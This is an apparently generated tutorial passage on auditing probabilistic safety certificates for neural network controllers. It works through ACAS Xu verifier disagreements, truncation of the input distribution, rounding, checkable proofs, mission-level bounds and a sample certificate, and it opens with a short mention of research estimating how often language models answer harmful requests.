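*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies a different source of randomness, the model's random sampling of tokens. It estimates how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to a fixed request. For most requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, importance sampling with 1,000 answers agreed with ordinary sampling of 10,000. The comparison cannot confirm very small estimates, because an event with probability 10⁻⁶ would usually not occur in 10,000 answers. Two papers from September 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, cite both this work and earlier research on multilevel splitting.

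## Checking a probability certificate

Suppose a supplier gives the engineer a document stating that her controller fails with probability at most 1%. She did not run the verifier herself, so she has to find out:

1. which event the figure describes, written as a condition on the output;
2. which input distribution the supplier assumed, and on what evidence;
3. what the supplier assumed about the dependence between inputs;
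4. what happened to any probability outside the verified region;
5. whether the figure is a proof, a confidence bound or an estimate;
6. whether rounding or a software fault could have changed it;
7. how the event relates to actual harm.

The order saves work, since there is no point in checking the arithmetic of a figure that describes the wrong event.

### A published disagreement

Goubault and colleagues compared their zonotopic structures with ProbStars on two further ACAS Xu properties, and the results do not agree. Tran and colleagues later ran ProbStars on the same two problems again with their tool StarV:

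| | Property 3, network 1-7 | Property 4, network 1-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopic structures | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| ProbStars 2023, approximate | [0.9801, 0.9804] | [0.9796, 0.98] |
| ProbStars 2023, "exact" | 0.976871 | 0.989244 |
| StarV, approximate | [0.984972, 0.985307] | 0.989244 |
| StarV, "exact" | 0.986574 | 0.989244 |
| StarV paper, ordinary sampling | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the event is that "clear of conflict" gets the lowest of the five scores. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the network's output indicates no threat. Property 3 forbids this advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, so Tran and colleagues list the result as a probability of violation. The zonotope tool's developers instead describe properties 3 and 4 as "true" on the whole input region. Here "true" means that the network breaks the requirement on every input, but a reader could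 take it to mean that the network is always safe there.

Breaking this requirement may still be harmless. The benchmark's 2017 definition exempts networks 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9 from both properties. These networks handle encounters in which the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

Both groups also use the same independent Gaussian inputs, with the edges of the box three standard deviations from the mean. They treat the probability outside the box differently.

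Each input stays inside its limits with probability 0.9973, and 0.9973⁵ is 0.98657. This is StarV's "exact" answer for property 3. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading, which leaves four random inputs, and 0.9973⁴ is 0.98924, again the published figure. Tran does not divide the probability of a ProbStar by that of the input box. Write E for the event and B for the input box. Then

P(E and B) = P(E given B) · P(B).

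StarV reports the left side, 0.986574. Goubault and colleagues cut their input intervals off at the edges of the box but still let the masses add up to 1, so they get 1 because E occurs everywhere in the box. Both values are correct, but they are different probabilities.

An engineer whose noise really is Gaussian needs P(E) instead, which lies between P(E and B) and P(E and B) + 1 − P(B). StarV prints this range in separate columns, and for property 3 it runs from 0.986574 to 1. The probability outside the box matters far more for rare failures. On network 1-6, StarV computes a probability of about 0.000009 for violating property 2 inside the box, but the probability outside the box is 0.0134. The upper limit for the full Gaussian is therefore about 1,500 times the figure for the box.

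If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, P(B) can be anywhere from 0.9865 to 0.9973.

### The part that remains unexplained

Truncation does not explain the 2023 ProbStar figures for property 3. Dividing them by 0.986574 gives 0.990 for the "exact" value and 0.993 to 0.994 for the approximate interval, when both should be 1.

The stars that the approximate mode drops cannot be the reason either, because its upper limit includes their probability and should be at least 0.986574. Even in the newer StarV run, the upper limit is about 0.0013 too low. All 500 output sets in StarV's "exact" run are unsafe, so no part of the box is safe. The calculation therefore lost some probability, and the published accounts contain no explanation.

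Numerical integration is a plausible cause. The ProbStar developers cite several methods for estimating the Gaussian probability of a polytope, including the one in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016). That method is a form of importance sampling whose relative error vanishes in a limit far out in the tails. This makes it attractive for rare events but does not bound the error of a particular run. The "exact" mode also adds up one such estimate for each unsafe output set, and property 2 on network 1-6 has 80,621 of these sets.

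Repeated runs of the same program on that network gave quite different answers. The "exact" estimate published in 2023 was 0.0000187. When the zonotope tool's developers ran the program, they got 0.0000156 with eight processor cores, 0.0000068 with four and 0.0000072 with one, although the number of cores has no effect on how often the network fails.

Ordinary sampling casts doubt on all of these values. Tran and colleagues also ran the network on 10 million random inputs and report a violation rate of 0.0000004, or four violations. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.0000001 to 0.000001. StarV's "exact" estimate implies about 91 violations, and even the lower limit from its approximate mode, 0.0000039, implies 39. Either the estimates are several times too high or the samples came from a different distribution. Truncation cannot explain the difference, because dividing by the probability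 of the box changes the result by less than 2%.

All of this is consistent with the zonotopic interval of 0 to 0.02 for network 1-6. But an engineer should check which steps are exact before using the word "exact" in a safety case.

She could have found the missing probability without knowing any of this. If an event occurs everywhere in a box, its probability within that box must equal the probability of the box. More generally, the probabilities of the satisfied, violated and undecided parts must add up to the total probability.

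### Rounding

Soundness proofs usually ignore rounding. In the common double-precision format,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

A network with such large weights can behave differently depending on the order in which a program adds them. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used very large weights to build a network that the verifier MIPVerify certified as robust although it was not. The same year, Jia and Rinard found inputs at which an ordinary trained network violated a robustness claim made by a complete verifier. Szász and colleagues later fooled every verifier they tested.

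Rounding errors can affect both the verifier's calculation and the deployed network's. PyRAT's pessimistic rounding accounts for them in the verifier's calculation, but Lemesle and colleagues note that users can switch it off for speed, so a certificate has to record whether it was on. The engineer still has to account for rounding in her deployed controller, for example by proving the property with a margin larger than the worst rounding error.

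A probability bound also requires adding up the probabilities of the boxes. Boetius and colleagues do not address rounding in this sum. In double precision, adding 10 million probabilities that total at most 1 causes an error of at most about 10⁻⁹. This error is negligible for a bound of 5%, but not for a bound of 10⁻⁹.

Single precision, which is common on graphics cards, can make a bound invalid. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Suppose the running total of the satisfied boxes is 0.5, and the program adds 5 million boxes with probability 4 × 10⁻⁸ each, one at a time. Each addition rounds up to the next number, so the total rises to about 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the reported lower bound may exceed the true probability. To prevent this, the program can round the lower bound down and the upper bound up at each step.

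### Software faults and checkable proofs

A programming mistake can also make a sound algorithm produce a false certificate. For instance, if two satisfied boxes overlap, the program counts the shared part twice and the lower bound comes out too high.

Sampling can reveal large errors in a certificate with little computation. If the certified limit on the failure probability is 1% but 30 of 1,000 random runs fail, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 2%, so the proof is probably wrong, or the sampler uses a different input distribution. This check is too weak to be useful for a limit of one in a billion.

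Testing a range verifier is harder, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone knows of a counterexample. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues released a benchmark of networks trained to violate specified properties at chosen inputs that the usual searches have difficulty finding. Any verifier that reports a proof of one of these properties is wrong, and the benchmark revealed bugs in established tools. But a verifier that passes may still contain bugs that these networks do not trigger.

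Another remedy is to have the verifier write down a proof that a much simpler program can check. In 2022, Isac and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou. The proof splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. For each case, it lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. Take the box of the example unit with a at most 0.75 and b at most 1, and the claim that z stays below 2:

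- If the neuron is active, then z = a + b. Adding a ≤ 0.75 and b ≤ 1 gives a + b ≤ 1.75, which contradicts a + b ≥ 2.
- If the neuron is inactive, then z = 0, which contradicts z ≥ 2.

Finding the right cases and multipliers can take hours for a large network, but checking them requires only addition and multiplication. Desmartin and colleagues wrote such a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that computes with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check.

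For a probability bound, the checker would also have to confirm that the boxes do not overlap, that their probabilities are correct, and that the sum is rounded in the safe direction. Undecided boxes need no proof, since the interval already allows for either outcome. The engineer no longer has to trust the verifier, but must still trust the checker and the file that describes the network.

### From one decision to a mission

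A certificate usually covers one decision, whereas the engineer cares about a whole mission. If decision i fails with probability at most pᵢ, the union bound gives

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + … + p_N.

If each decision fails with probability 0.00001, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions is at most 0.01, regardless of how the decisions depend on each other over time. If the decisions are independent, the probability is 0.00995, so assuming independence would barely tighten the bound. If a fixed sensor offset makes either every decision fail or none, the probability is 0.00001.

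The bound quickly becomes uninformative in long missions. At ten decisions per second, 1,000 decisions take 100 seconds, and the bound reaches 1 in less than three hours.

Sometimes harm requires at least five failures in one mission. The average number of failures in 1,000 decisions is at most 0.01, so by Markov's inequality the probability of five or more is at most 0.002. Raising the per-decision bound of 0.00001 to the fifth power would give a far smaller number, but only independence between failures could justify it.

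If one bound covers every decision, the confidence level does not depend on the length of the mission. An engineer who has 95% confidence that the failure probability per decision is at most 0.00001 has the same confidence in the limit of 0.01 for the whole mission. If she estimated a separate bound for each stage, the bounds' chances of being wrong would add up.

All this requires the input distribution to match the inputs the controller will receive. A controller affects its own later inputs, since braking late shortens the distance it measures next, so the distribution at decision 500 can differ from the one at the start. The union bound depends only on the average of the pᵢ, so the engineer does not need a separate certificate for each decision. Her distribution only needs to describe the input at a randomly chosen decision from a randomly chosen mission flown with this controller. Recordings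 made with an older controller may follow a different distribution.

She can also model the loop itself. Katz et al. (2023), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, did this for aircraft collision avoidance networks. A verifier finds which advisories the network could give in each part of the state space, and a probabilistic model of the aircraft's motion gives the probability of moving from one state to the next. Because the verifier's set may include advisories the network would never give, Katz et al. adapted the usual model-checking calculation to cover every advisory in the set. The guarantee applies to the whole encounter, but it depends on the motion model as much as a single-decision bound depends on the input distribution.

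When StarV analyses a controlled system over time, the runs that satisfy a condition at some point may form several overlapping sets S₁, …, Sₙ. Inclusion-exclusion gives the exact probability of their union by adding the probabilities of the individual sets, subtracting those of the pairwise intersections, adding those of the triple intersections, and so on. With 20 sets, this sum has more than a million terms. Using the largest individual probability as a lower bound and the sum of the individual probabilities as an upper bound takes less computation.

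Results for several mission lengths give the engineer another simple check. Tran reports the following for a car with adaptive cruise control:

| Time steps | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

The formula on the slides describes the event that, at some time within the period, the gap to the car in front becomes too short and stays too short for five steps. A longer period gives this event more chances to occur, so its probability cannot fall, but the reported probability falls when the period increases from 20 to 30 steps. In the English description on the same slides, the event is instead that whenever the gap is too short, it stays too short for five steps. If this must hold throughout the period, its probability cannot rise as the period gets longer, but the reported probability rises when the period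 increases from 10 to 20 steps. Under either reading, at least one interval is wrong or the runs had different settings, which the slides do not mention.

### From the property to harm

The cruise-control property counts a gap as too short if it is below 10 + 1.4v, where v is the car's speed. At 30 metres per second, the threshold is 52 metres. Cars often drive closer than this without crashing, so the probability of a short gap may be much higher than the probability of a crash.

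The reverse error is more dangerous. A controller could keep its distance by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. In general,

P(harm) ≤ P(property fails) + P(harm although the property holds).

A verifier bounds only the first term. The second term depends on the brakes, the other drivers and anything else the property leaves out, so the engineer needs separate evidence that it is small.

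### A certificate for the example unit

The example unit is small enough for a complete certificate. Its exact failure probability under independent uniform errors is 1/16. Nobody would know this value for a realistic network, so the certificate uses the grid of 256 boxes instead.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | For one reading, the event has probability between 12/256 and 20/256, or about 0.047 to 0.078. |
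| Network | z = max(0, a + b), in real arithmetic. |
| Event | z is at least 2. |
| Input distribution | a is uniform on [−2, 2] and b is uniform on [−1, 1]. These are assumptions for illustration, and no measurements support them. |
| Error in the distribution | If the true joint distribution is within total variation distance e of the assumed one, the interval widens by e on each side. |
| Dependence | a and b are independent, again by assumption. If their dependence is unknown, the interval is [0, 0.25]. |
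| Removed probability | None. The grid covers every possible input. |
| Type of claim | Proof. The calculation uses no random samples. |
| Method | The grid has boxes 0.25 wide and 0.125 high, each with probability 1/256. The event always occurs in 12 boxes and may occur in 8. In the other 236 it does not occur, except possibly at a single corner point. |
| Rounding in the proof | None. Double precision represents all the corners, sums and probabilities exactly. |
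| Rounding in use | In double precision, rounding a, b and their sum changes the probability by less than 10⁻¹⁶. |
| How to check it | Add a and b at the lower left and upper right corners of each box, compare both sums with 2, and count the boxes. |
| Repeated readings | Over N readings, the event occurs at least once with probability at most 20N/256, under any dependence over time. Beyond 12 readings this gives no information. |
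| Link to harm | The event means that the command reaches its limit. The claim does not cover damage at lower commands or faults in the valve. |
| Validity | The certificate lapses if anyone changes the network, the sensors or the limit. |
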